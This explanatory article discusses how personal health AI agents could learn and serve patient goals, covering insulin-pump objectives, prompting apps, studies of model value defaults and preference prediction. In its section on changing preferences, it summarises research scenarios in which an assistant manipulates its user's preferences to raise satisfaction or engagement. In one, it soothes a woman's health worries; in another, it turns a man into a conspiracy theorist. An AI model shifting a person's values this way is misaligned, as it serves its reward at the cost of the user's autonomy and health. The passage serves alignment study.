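However, when Chandak and colleagues examined how changes to a profile affected its ranking, they found that the models sometimes weighed mildly low and mildly high glucose differently from the index. This could matter a great deal for profiles A and B, because the largest contribution to the gap between them, 12 points, comes from the extra time B spends mildly low. A model could agree with experts on most profiles and still rank a pair like this wrongly. Closer agreement with the index would also bring a model closer only to the clinicians' values. The study did not examine whether the models would change their rankings for a patient with different priorities.

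### The objective inside an insulin pump

Some devices already act on a glucose objective automatically. An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that adjusts the dose every few minutes. In one common design, the program predicts the next few hours of glucose for many possible doses. It adds up a penalty for every predicted value that misses the target and chooses the dose with the lowest total. This total is a cost function, which is an objective function with the sign reversed.

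Time in range would make a poor objective function because it counts 190 mg/dL and 300 mg/dL equally, as out of range. Klonoff and colleagues note that engineers typically increase the penalty as glucose moves further from a safe level. Designers can also penalize lows more than highs. As a simplified example, let the penalty be the squared distance from a target of 110 mg/dL, multiplied by four if glucose is below the target. A prediction of 90 then gets a penalty of 4 × 20² = 1,600, the same as a prediction of 150 (40² = 1,600).

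The patient can usually influence this function by changing the target, within the manufacturer's limits. If she raises it to 130 before a long walk, the penalty is 6,400 for a prediction of 90 but only 400 for a prediction of 150, so the program gives less insulin. Hard limits also apply, whatever the target. For example, the program may cap the dose and stop insulin altogether when it predicts a dangerous low.

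Open-source systems, of which the best known are OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop, give patients more control. People with diabetes and their families built the first ones when they could not yet buy what they wanted. These systems rely mostly on explicit rules rather than a cost function. The program forecasts the user's glucose, then raises or lowers the insulin to bring the forecast to the user's target. Anyone can read the code, and users can adjust more of the settings than commercial systems usually allow. A patient can therefore find out exactly what goal her pump is programmed to pursue, which no consumer health agent offers.

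These systems also work well. In *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Burnside, Lewis and colleagues randomised 97 children and adults in New Zealand to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61% to 71% with the open-source system and fallen from 58% to 55% without automation. No one in either group had a severe low.

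The evidence for commercial systems supports the same conclusion on more than one measure. *Defining a glycemic persistence index (GPI) for continuous glucose monitoring* (Zhang, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of 168 adults with a new score for lasting high glucose. The score is the largest number k for which glucose stayed at or above k mg/dL for at least k minutes of the day. Automated delivery lowered this score too, compared with a pump and sensor alone.

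Glucose is an unusually convenient target because nearly everyone with diabetes wants less time at both extremes, and the sensor shows the result within minutes. But an objective function based on glucose leaves out much of what the patient experiences, such as the alarm that wakes her at night and the effort of estimating the carbohydrates in every meal. She might accept a few percentage points less time in range in exchange for fewer interruptions, but the target setting gives her no direct way to choose that.

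### A price for interrupting people

Burden is harder to ignore in software that sends health prompts, because people who find the prompts annoying stop responding. Much of this software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The PEARL exercise trial used this method to choose its prompts.

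HeartSteps is an activity app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion such as a short walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version whose reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. Because of the logarithm, an increase from 100 to 200 steps counts about as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000, so the program is rewarded for helping inactive people too.

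An earlier study with 37 adults found that the suggestions lost their effect over time. Liao and colleagues therefore added a "dosage" variable as a stand-in for burden. At each decision point, the program multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the previous decision point, so a message's effect on the dosage halves in a little under three days. The program uses the dosage to estimate how much another message would reduce later activity, and is more likely to send one the more its immediate benefit appears to exceed that reduction. If the sensors indicate that the user may be driving, it sends nothing, which is a limit in the sense of step 5. The program learned separately for each person. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that 91 users took part in the trial.

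Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, has a more explicit price. It works with an electric toothbrush that records how long and how hard the user brushes, and decides twice a day whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined the reward as

**reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt**

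Brushing quality is the number of seconds of brushing, minus the seconds with too much pressure, up to a maximum of 180. The cap prevents the program from encouraging people to brush for too long. If the program sends no prompt, the cost is zero. If it sends one, the planned cost had two parts:

- 100 points if the user has brushed well over the past week (a weighted average above 111 seconds) and has received prompts at more than about half of the recent opportunities
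- another 100 points if she has received prompts at more than about 80% of them, however well she has brushed

A user who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them gets a quality score of 120. If she has brushed well all week and received 60% of the possible prompts, sending one more reduces the reward to 20. If she has received 85%, the reward falls to −80. Had she brushed badly that week, the reward at 60% would stay at 120, because the designers assumed that people who brush well lose patience with prompts sooner.

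Trella and colleagues included the cost term because too many prompts could make later prompts less effective, not to protect the patient's comfort. They judged each version of the reward by total brushing quality alone, so if a user hated the messages but kept obeying them, their measure of success would not reflect her annoyance. A function that served her own goals would subtract the annoyance even when it had no effect on her teeth.

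The designers tested the penalty in simulations and found that a reward without it always led to the worst brushing. But their brushing data came from people who had received no prompts, so they had to assume how irritation would affect users. They made simulated users less responsive at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty. The simulations show that the penalty works if this assumption is right, but they don't test whether real people behave this way.

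The real trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each for 70 days. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found good evidence that the program had learned when prompts help. For example, it learned to send them in the evening to people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. It also learned that a morning prompt did little for people who already brushed nearly as long as they should and had opened the app. The paper did not include the trial's main analysis of health effects.

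However, the program learned one set of weights for all participants. Two people with the same recent record had the same chance of a prompt, even if one found the messages helpful and the other found them patronising. Sharing weights was practical because 140 decisions per person provide very little data. In a later simulation based on the trial, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared weights and 69.4 seconds with separate weights. Separate weights would have made almost no difference to brushing, so any benefit from them would have to come from goals that the reward left out.

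The trial also had hard limits. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks in Oralytics and in a second prompting trial, MiWaves. In both, staff or software checked that the number of prompts stayed between a minimum and a maximum, and neither trial recorded a violation. In MiWaves, however, the program's list of participants no longer matched the real one after staff removed some fraudulent participants, and one participant received the prompt decision meant for another. A similar fault could make a personal agent apply one patient's objective function to another patient, however well the function was designed.

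Simple preferences can also go out of date. Before the Oralytics trial, participants gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that these times can stop matching people's actual habits, so that a well-planned prompt arrives at the wrong moment. An agent would have to keep learning what its user wants, and her views on fatigue or medication are much harder to observe than when she brushes her teeth.

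The conversational agents now on sale have no comparable reward while they are in use. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the field, found no live study in which a language model reasoned about which of a fixed set of actions to take, the kind of choice HeartSteps and Oralytics make between sending a message and not sending one. The survey's examples of language models in real use, including a health coach, hold open-ended conversations but do not use the model's reasoning to improve long-term outcomes. For now, the systems with a precise objective each handle only one narrow decision.

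### What resists a score

A wider function would have to include things that matter to patients but are hard to quantify, such as dignity. A man might take off his glucose sensor at the swimming pool because he doesn't want strangers to ask about it. An interviewer could ask how many days of life he would give up to avoid their questions, and he might answer. But dignity also concerns how the agent treats him. It could get him to take a tablet by explaining the benefits honestly or by exaggerating the danger. If his health were the same either way, a function that scores only health outcomes would rate the two equally. A designer could add a constraint that forbids deception, but would find it much harder to write a rule against condescension.

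A patient's preferences may not reflect her family obligations. Suppose the patient who must choose between X and Y looks after a husband with dementia. Six tired years might be worse than five good ones if fatigue would prevent her from lifting him, or better if he is likely to need her for all six. The agent could add "able to care for her husband" to the list of outcomes, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give it. Elicitation methods measure what she would prefer, and she might prefer to be free of the work but have no intention of giving it up. If the agent treated her answer as a full account of her goals, it could recommend the treatment that makes her life easier and leaves him without care.

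Some patients have not yet formed the goals an agent would need. The woman with the HbA1c of 6.2% may have no settled view of life with diabetes in the week of her result. A standard gamble would still produce a number, but the agent could not tell from it that she had made up her answer on the spot. The agent also could not safely use the utility she is likely to have in five years, because her choices now will affect what she comes to value. It would do better to explain what the decision depends on. For a patient choosing between X and Y, this is whether she would give up one year in six to be rid of the fatigue, and she may need a few weeks to find out.

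## How could an agent learn what a patient wants?

Before a patient tells an agent her goals, its underlying model is already more likely to give some kinds of advice than others. These defaults determine the agent's advice on anything she leaves open. To serve her in particular, the agent has to move from them towards her priorities. It can learn these from what she tells it, what she does and, if she can no longer speak for herself, what she said and did earlier.

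### The values a model starts with

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults with VALUEPRISM, which combines 50 written clinical dilemmas with a statistical method. The method uses a decision-maker's choices to infer how they prioritize four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in her best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding foreseeable harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly).

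A language model drafted the dilemmas from real cases in the literature. Physicians then reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60. Each remaining case offers two medically reasonable options and leaves little room for a third. In one, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge them.

Each option carries a tag for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it violates it. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives four differences, A, B, N and J, each between −2 and 2. Neither option may be better on every value, so each choice sacrifices something. The method then finds the four weights a, b, n and j that best explain a decision-maker's choices in the formula

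**log-odds of choosing option 1 = a × A + b × B + n × N + j × J**

Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and higher values mean a higher chance. In the psychiatric case, the involuntary hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge promotes autonomy and is neutral on the other three values, so that A = −2, B = 1, N = 1 and J = −1. Someone with weights of 0.6 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.4 for nonmaleficence and 0.1 for justice gets log-odds of −0.4, a 40% chance of choosing the hold. If the weight for autonomy were only 0.1, the chance would be 65%. Finally, the researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

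Twelve models answered every case ten times each, and 25 US physicians answered every case once. Eleven of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent in the cases that split the physicians most.

Nobody asked the physicians the same question ten times, so a single doctor might be just as consistent as a model. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, but it matters more in a model because millions of people may use the same one and receive the same judgment, whereas a patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another.

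Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. This is worrying for a personal agent because each case includes the wishes of the patient or her representative. In a further test with three models, the researchers reversed the meaning of the value-laden sentences, and the recommendation changed in only 23% of cases. Some of the unchanged recommendations may have been reasonable, since a patient's wishes are not the only consideration, but the result suggests that a model's defaults can outweigh much of the information about values in a case.

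The exact profiles are less certain than the percentages suggest. When eight physicians retagged the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of tags on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.527, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The physicians mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a value at all, rather than in which direction. With the new tags, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two. The order of the models by their distance from the physicians changed less. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT 5.2 weighed these cases differently from this panel than that it ranked a particular value second.

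The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and the study included no panel of patients. As with the clinicians' glucose index, a model that matched the physicians perfectly could still be wrong for the woman using it. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured an equal distribution of resources over benefit to the patient. It makes a similar point about this finding, and says the most important next step is to steer models towards the decisions of real patients, families and care teams.

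Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician and one of the VALUEPRISM researchers, has argued for collecting human decisions on a far larger scale. His preprint *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) concerns how to measure alignment when a model must choose between categories, as in triage, the decision about which patients to treat first. *The Human Values Project* (2025) proposes an international effort whose main component would record how professionals and laypeople decide in many clinical situations, and how they think one should decide. These records could show where a model's default choices differ from ordinary people's. They would also give an agent a better first guess at what a patient wants, though they would not reveal any one patient's wishes.

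### Does it help to tell the model?

The most direct way to replace a default is to instruct the model. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write four conversations about the same case of breast cancer, each with a different style of doctor. The paternalistic doctor recommended a mastectomy and pressed for it. The "interpretive" doctor, who is meant to help the patient work out her own values, asked what mattered most in her life, heard about her job and her children, and arrived at a plan that avoided chemotherapy if possible. A model can evidently adopt a style on request, but GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the conversations couldn't test whether a real patient's values would change the advice.

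*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this more directly by giving four models an oncology case and a cardiology case. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12 statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 on the scale, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time she stated any, but their recommendations shifted on average by between 13% and 27% of the largest possible shift, or roughly half a point to one point. When her statement implied a direction, DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved that way, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time.

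Basu then used the cardiology case to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to give more weight to the patient's values. Requiring the model to list her values before reasoning led to a slightly smaller shift. When the model had to score each treatment against several criteria, it shifted in the right direction for five of the eight relevant statements (62.5%), up from four (50%). None of the improvements was statistically significant.

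This was a small pilot in which the models rated their own advice and answered each question once. It also had no standard for how much a preference should change a recommendation. If a patient has chest pain, perhaps her taste for natural remedies should change very little. The more robust finding is that an agent can acknowledge a preference without acting on it. An agent that replies "since you'd rather avoid another tablet" may still give the same advice it gives everyone. A user could check by asking what it would have recommended if she had stated the opposite preference.

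A patient can only give an instruction if she knows what she wants. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) propose in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* that a language model could help her make vague values precise before she consents to treatment. She would first talk to her doctor, then explore the options with the model at home, and the doctor would review a report of that conversation before the final decision. The model could also learn how she reasons, for example whether she understands risks better as numbers or as stories. Allen and colleagues recognise that a system with this much influence over how she forms her values could steer them. Formal elicitation methods, such as the time trade-off, are slower but leave a record of the questions that led to each answer.

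### Learning from examples of a person's choices

A patient could show the agent examples of her decisions and let it infer her values, instead of describing them herself. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models received 20 examples of one person's judgments about which patient should get a donated kidney, then predicted that person's other judgments. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement in the predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same examples correctly predicted 82% of judgments when people had to choose, and 76% when they could remain undecided. So the examples contained information about the person's priorities that the language models failed to extract.

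Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had more success predicting choices that patients make for themselves in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*. The researchers gave GPT-4 28 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost, and it predicted 20 more of that patient's choices with about 70% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In the same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), on kidney transplant offers, GPT-4 correctly predicted 75.5% of choices when given one earlier choice and 80% when given five.

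Both studies used synthetic patients, whose answers the researchers generated from data on real patients. In the kidney study, a statistical model gave each synthetic patient a fixed set of preferences. Real people's preferences are likely to be less consistent. One choice reveals little about anyone, so the high starting accuracy in the kidney study suggests that much of the success came from knowing what most people prefer. An agent would be most useful to patients who differ from the majority, and average accuracy can hide how well it predicts their preferences.

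These findings suggest a practical design in which a language model holds the conversation and explains the options, while a simple statistical model keeps track of the patient's trade-offs. She could then inspect and correct the statistical model's weights, which is hard to do with what a language model has learned from 20 examples.

### Why an uncertain agent asks

An agent that treats its first guess about a patient's goals as settled has no reason to check it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative, now called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends entirely on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with probabilities for the different things she might want and updates them as it observes her. If it learns that she wants coffee in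 the morning, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

Suppose a man has missed four of his last ten blood pressure tablets. His agent estimates a 60% chance that he forgot them and a 40% chance that he skipped them because they make him dizzy. It can send reminders or draft a message to his doctor about the tablets. It can also ask him first why he missed them, which adds one point of annoyance. The scores in the table are invented.

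| Action | He forgets (60%) | He gets dizzy (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send reminders | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Draft a message to the doctor | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then do what fits | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent has to act at once, its best expected score is 4. With an honest answer, it can choose the right action in either case and score 10, minus the penalty for asking. The answer is therefore worth 6 points, and asking makes sense as long as the penalty is smaller than that. If the agent were already 98% sure that he forgets, reminders would have an expected score of 9.6, and it should send them without asking.

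The human in an assistance game also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns by watching someone cross a grid with two rewarding areas. The robot learns more about what she values if she goes out of her way to visit both areas than if she takes the best route, which shows it little beyond the most valuable spot. In the same way, the man could help his agent more by saying "I skip them on days when I drive" than by skipping them in silence.

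*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language agent built on this principle. The agent writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the likely answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act if it knew the answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In planning household tasks, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

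The agent also asked fewer questions when users could easily correct it afterwards. This would suit a health agent that suggests recipes, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, but not one that reorders medication. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. A more capable model may therefore be more likely to resolve an ambiguity without asking, unless its designers give it an incentive to ask.

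The users in these experiments were language models, and none of the tasks concerned health. Simulated patients were much easier to help than real ones in the British study by Bean and colleagues, so the results could well be worse with people. The man might blame his memory because he is embarrassed to admit that he distrusts the tablets. The theory also assumes that the human already knows her own reward, which isn't true of a patient who hasn't yet formed a view of her treatment.

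### What a skipped dose reveals

Asking questions takes time, so an agent with access to sensors may try to infer what the patient wants from behaviour instead. Copilot Health already does a little of this when it takes dismissed suggestions into account. The man's missed tablets show how hard the inference is, because at least four explanations fit and each calls for a different response.

| Reason for skipping | What the data might show | What would help |
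|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Missed doses when his routine changes, such as at weekends | A reminder |
| A side effect | Missed doses after he reports dizziness, or before long drives | A question to the doctor about the dose or another drug |
| Cost | Gaps before each refill | A cheaper version or help with the price |
| A preference | Missed doses that continue although he has read the reminders | A conversation about whether the treatment is worth it to him |

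More data can help an agent work out why a patient misses doses. Suppose it first considers forgetting four times as likely as cost, then notices that the missed doses cluster in the week before each refill. If this pattern would appear in 80% of people who are trying to save money and 10% of people who forget, the odds of forgetting to cost become 4 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.8, so cost is now twice as likely. But the calculation covers only the explanations on the agent's list. The patient might instead be sharing the tablets with his wife, or taking them from a weekly box while the sensor sits on the original bottle.

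Even with perfect data, an agent may be unable to tell from a patient's behaviour what the patient wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for learning goals from behaviour, finds a reward that would make the observed actions sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many different rewards usually fit the same actions. The ambiguity grows if people make mistakes. A man who skips his tablets may not value the treatment, or he may value it highly and keep putting it off. His behaviour is the same in both cases, but he would resent help in the first and welcome it in the second. The agent can't resolve this by choosing the simplest explanation, as the title of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states.

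Behaviour can still give the agent a reason to start a conversation. The agent could ask, "You've missed a few tablets in the last week of each month. Is something getting in the way?" This raises the pattern without assuming what it means. The agent should probably also keep the patient's answer separate from its own inferences, so that it doesn't record "he told me the tablets make him dizzy" and "he seems not to care about his blood pressure" as the same kind of fact.

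### When preferences change

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, observe that existing health software often adjusts its suggestions to a user's behaviour but rarely reconsiders its assumptions about her goals. They propose that an agent should revisit its conclusions about her preferences, goals and risk tolerance when new evidence contradicts them, and renegotiate them with her. For example, if a woman who wanted to run a marathon hasn't run for six weeks, the agent could ask whether she still wants to before sending another training plan. The paper illustrates the framework with use cases but doesn't test it in a trial.

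Updating works well enough when the new preference clearly replaces the old one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. For health reasons, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either disregard her earlier instruction or overrule an adult's choice about her own dinner.

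The agent may also have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her instead. She ends up content with her diet and with the assistant, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

To analyse such cases, they let the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob initially scores the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive after three. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore always choose to change him if it looks at least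 three steps ahead. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

Relying only on the preferences a person had at the beginning also fails, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of a therapy chatbot that has learned what its user, Charlie, approves of. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the beginning, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". It is a serious flaw for a patient, since recovery often involves wanting different things.

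Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should optimise when preferences change. Each one either encouraged the AI to influence the person in ways they might not want or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. So no formula settles whether the agent should obey the earlier or the later Alice. Carroll and colleagues remain fairly optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose wishes change.

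A health agent can't avoid influencing what a patient wants, because even a good explanation of diabetes is supposed to do that. It could make its influence easier to judge by telling the patient when its advice departs from a goal she set earlier, and by keeping that goal in her own words so that she can compare them. Its designers could also avoid rewarding it for her satisfaction, because it can raise her satisfaction by lowering her ambitions.

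### Commitments made in advance

Alice's request is a mild form of a commitment that some people with severe mental illness make. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during a manic episode she sleeps very little, spends recklessly and insists that she has never felt better. While well, she can write an advance statement of how she wants to be treated in the next episode. Some people also use the statement to ask clinicians to disregard any objections they make during the episode. Ethicists call this kind of statement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The legal force of such documents varies from place to place.

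A personal health agent could notice the early signs of an episode. A patient might instruct it to message her sister if she sleeps less than four hours for three nights in a row, then tell it on the third night not to send the message because she is only finishing a project. She may be right, since data from a watch can look much the same whether she is meeting a deadline or starting an episode. Always accepting her latest instruction would defeat the purpose of the earlier one, but always following the earlier one would sometimes expose her to her family's scrutiny over a few late nights.

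Her case differs from Alice's in the reason for giving the earlier self priority. Alice has changed her mind about dinner, which people are entitled to do. The woman with bipolar disorder has predicted that an illness will temporarily impair her judgment, and she has described how to recognise it. That prediction supports a narrow commitment with a specific trigger, a limited action such as one message to a person she chose, and an easy way to cancel it while she is well. It gives much less support to an agent that decides by itself that she is no longer competent. Sleep data can't establish incompetence, and an agent that treated disagreement as a symptom would leave her no way to object.

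### When the patient can no longer say

If a patient loses the capacity to decide, someone else has to judge what she would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about whether she would want to continue artificial nutrition. Relatives often judge poorly in such situations. Earp and colleagues describe them as only slightly better than chance when no treatment is clearly best, and *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which relatives misjudged the patient's wishes in about a third of cases.

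Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use public surveys to estimate a patient's wishes from those of people of similar age, gender and background. Critics objected that this would treat her as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore suggested a personalised version, the P4. This would be a language model further trained on material from the patient herself, such as emails, social media posts, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. Relatives and doctors could then ask it what she would probably choose. With her permission, a personal health agent could supply much of this material.

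In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the closest thing to a large test of prediction, Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were not language models and had no access to anyone's emails. They were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' own partners, the usual alternative. Even the best result was wrong for roughly three in ten people, on a single yes-or-no question.

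Supporters of the P4 also cite studies outside medicine. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues cite one in which language models with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. That figure may overstate how often the models were right, because *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar result as 86% of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same survey twice. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have been right about 69% of the time.

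Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against the whole approach. If the patient's messages and records contain clear evidence of her wishes, her family can read it directly. Otherwise, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, in a style that sounds like her, and her family may mistake the model's guess for what she wanted. Training also removes context, so a joke to a friend ten years ago can count as much as a serious conversation last month.

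Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret them. This seems the better starting point, because anyone can check a quotation. But the dilemma is incomplete, because much of the evidence about a person is neither decisive nor absent, and a model might combine a hundred weak hints that no relative would have time to read. Nobody has shown whether a model can do this reliably.

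Medical records can mislead either kind of tool. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study in which the care orders in medical records matched patients' expressed wishes in only 30.2% of cases. Earp and colleagues suggested that training could give medical records extra weight. If those records mainly show what clinicians ordered, a P4 trained this way would present the clinicians' preferences as the patient's.

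Other critics doubt that accuracy would be enough. They think respecting a patient's autonomy requires someone who understands her reasons, and that a program that predicts her choice has only matched a pattern. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that the P4 is meant to support relatives in their decision. The objection is weaker if the prediction is one piece of evidence among several than if it replaces the family's discussion, provided that exhausted relatives don't defer to it.

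Predictions of what a patient wants are also unusually hard to check. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*, an article from October 2025, reports that Ahmad, a researcher developing such models with data from Harborview, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was correct. Even then, the illness may have changed the patient's views. Ahmad aims to be right about two-thirds of the time. Earp and colleagues recommend asking healthy people about hypothetical situations and comparing their answers with the predictions of relatives and of the P4. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures what people say about an illness they don't have. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also found that about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably, though most patients' wishes are stable.

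Some of these problems are smaller if the patient uses the system while she can still correct it. The P4's developers now describe it as a "patient co-pilot" that presents her with scenarios, learns how she weighs longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, and shows which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The study it cites, by Sim and colleagues, involved only 15 people, who had trained the agent themselves, so the figure is little evidence of how well the agent would do on decisions they had never discussed.

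Ballantyne and Style, two of the critics whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggested a use that particularly suits a personal health agent. The system would draft an advance directive from what it has learned, and the patient would edit and approve it while she is well. Her doctors would then have a document she has read, and the agent could ask her to review it after a new diagnosis or a death in the family.

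## Where do patients, clinicians and insurers want different things?

An AI agent that knows exactly what its patient wants still can't provide most of it, because a doctor has to prescribe the treatment, an insurer often has to pay for it, and both have their own aims. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ from hers and whose work she can't fully check. An agent in this older sense can be a person, and in medicine it has usually been the doctor.

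### The doctor as double agent

*Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) attributes most of the economic peculiarities of medicine to uncertainty. A patient can't test an operation before she has it, and few people have the same serious illness often enough to learn from experience. A patient also can't judge what a doctor's knowledge is worth to her without having that knowledge herself. She therefore leaves many decisions to the doctor, and society expects the doctor to care about her welfare in a way it doesn't expect of a salesman.

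A doctor treating an insured patient acts for the insurer as well as the patient. The patient pays only part of the price, so she has less reason to turn down care of little value. The insurer relies on the doctor to certify that a treatment is necessary, which makes the doctor what Arrow called a "controlling agent on behalf of the insurance companies". He considered this check far from perfect, because doctors may prescribe more than necessary for convenience or to please their patients.

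How a clinic is paid can influence how much care its doctors provide. Fee for service rewards more care because the clinic earns money for each visit, test and procedure. Under capitation, the clinic receives a fixed sum per patient and keeps what it doesn't spend, so it benefits from providing less. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, a 2026 paper on simulated payment rules, lists the known risks of fixing payment in advance as "creaming, skimping, dumping". These terms roughly mean that providers compete for patients who are cheap to treat, give too little care to those who are expensive, or avoid them.

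Blomqvist's *The doctor as double agent* compared the two arrangements mathematically. Healthcare Economist's *The doctor as a double agent* (2006) explains that in his 1991 model, a patient's wellbeing depends on her health and on what she can afford to buy. Her health depends on how ill she is and how much medical care she receives. The doctor knows more than she does about what care would achieve. Blomqvist found conditions under which contracts or legal incentives could overcome this gap in knowledge and lead to an efficient amount of care. A personal health agent might narrow the gap more directly by telling the patient the usual treatment for someone with her results.

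### One treatment, four preferences

In this invented case, a treatment would give a patient an extra 0.10 QALY, equivalent to about five weeks in full health. Her insurer would pay $20,000, she would pay $500, and a fee-for-service clinic would make a $1,500 profit. At $100,000 per QALY, the health gain is worth $10,000.

The table assumes that the clinic receives the whole $20,500 and spends $19,000 of it on expenses. It also assumes that the second clinic must pay for the treatment out of its fixed sum.

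| Party | Gain | Cost | Net | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Health worth $10,000 | $500 | +$9,500 | Treat |
| Insurer that values her health | Health worth $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 | Refuse |
| Fee-for-service clinic | $20,500 | $19,000 | +$1,500 | Treat |
| Clinic paid a fixed sum | $500 | $19,000 | −$18,500 | Don't treat |

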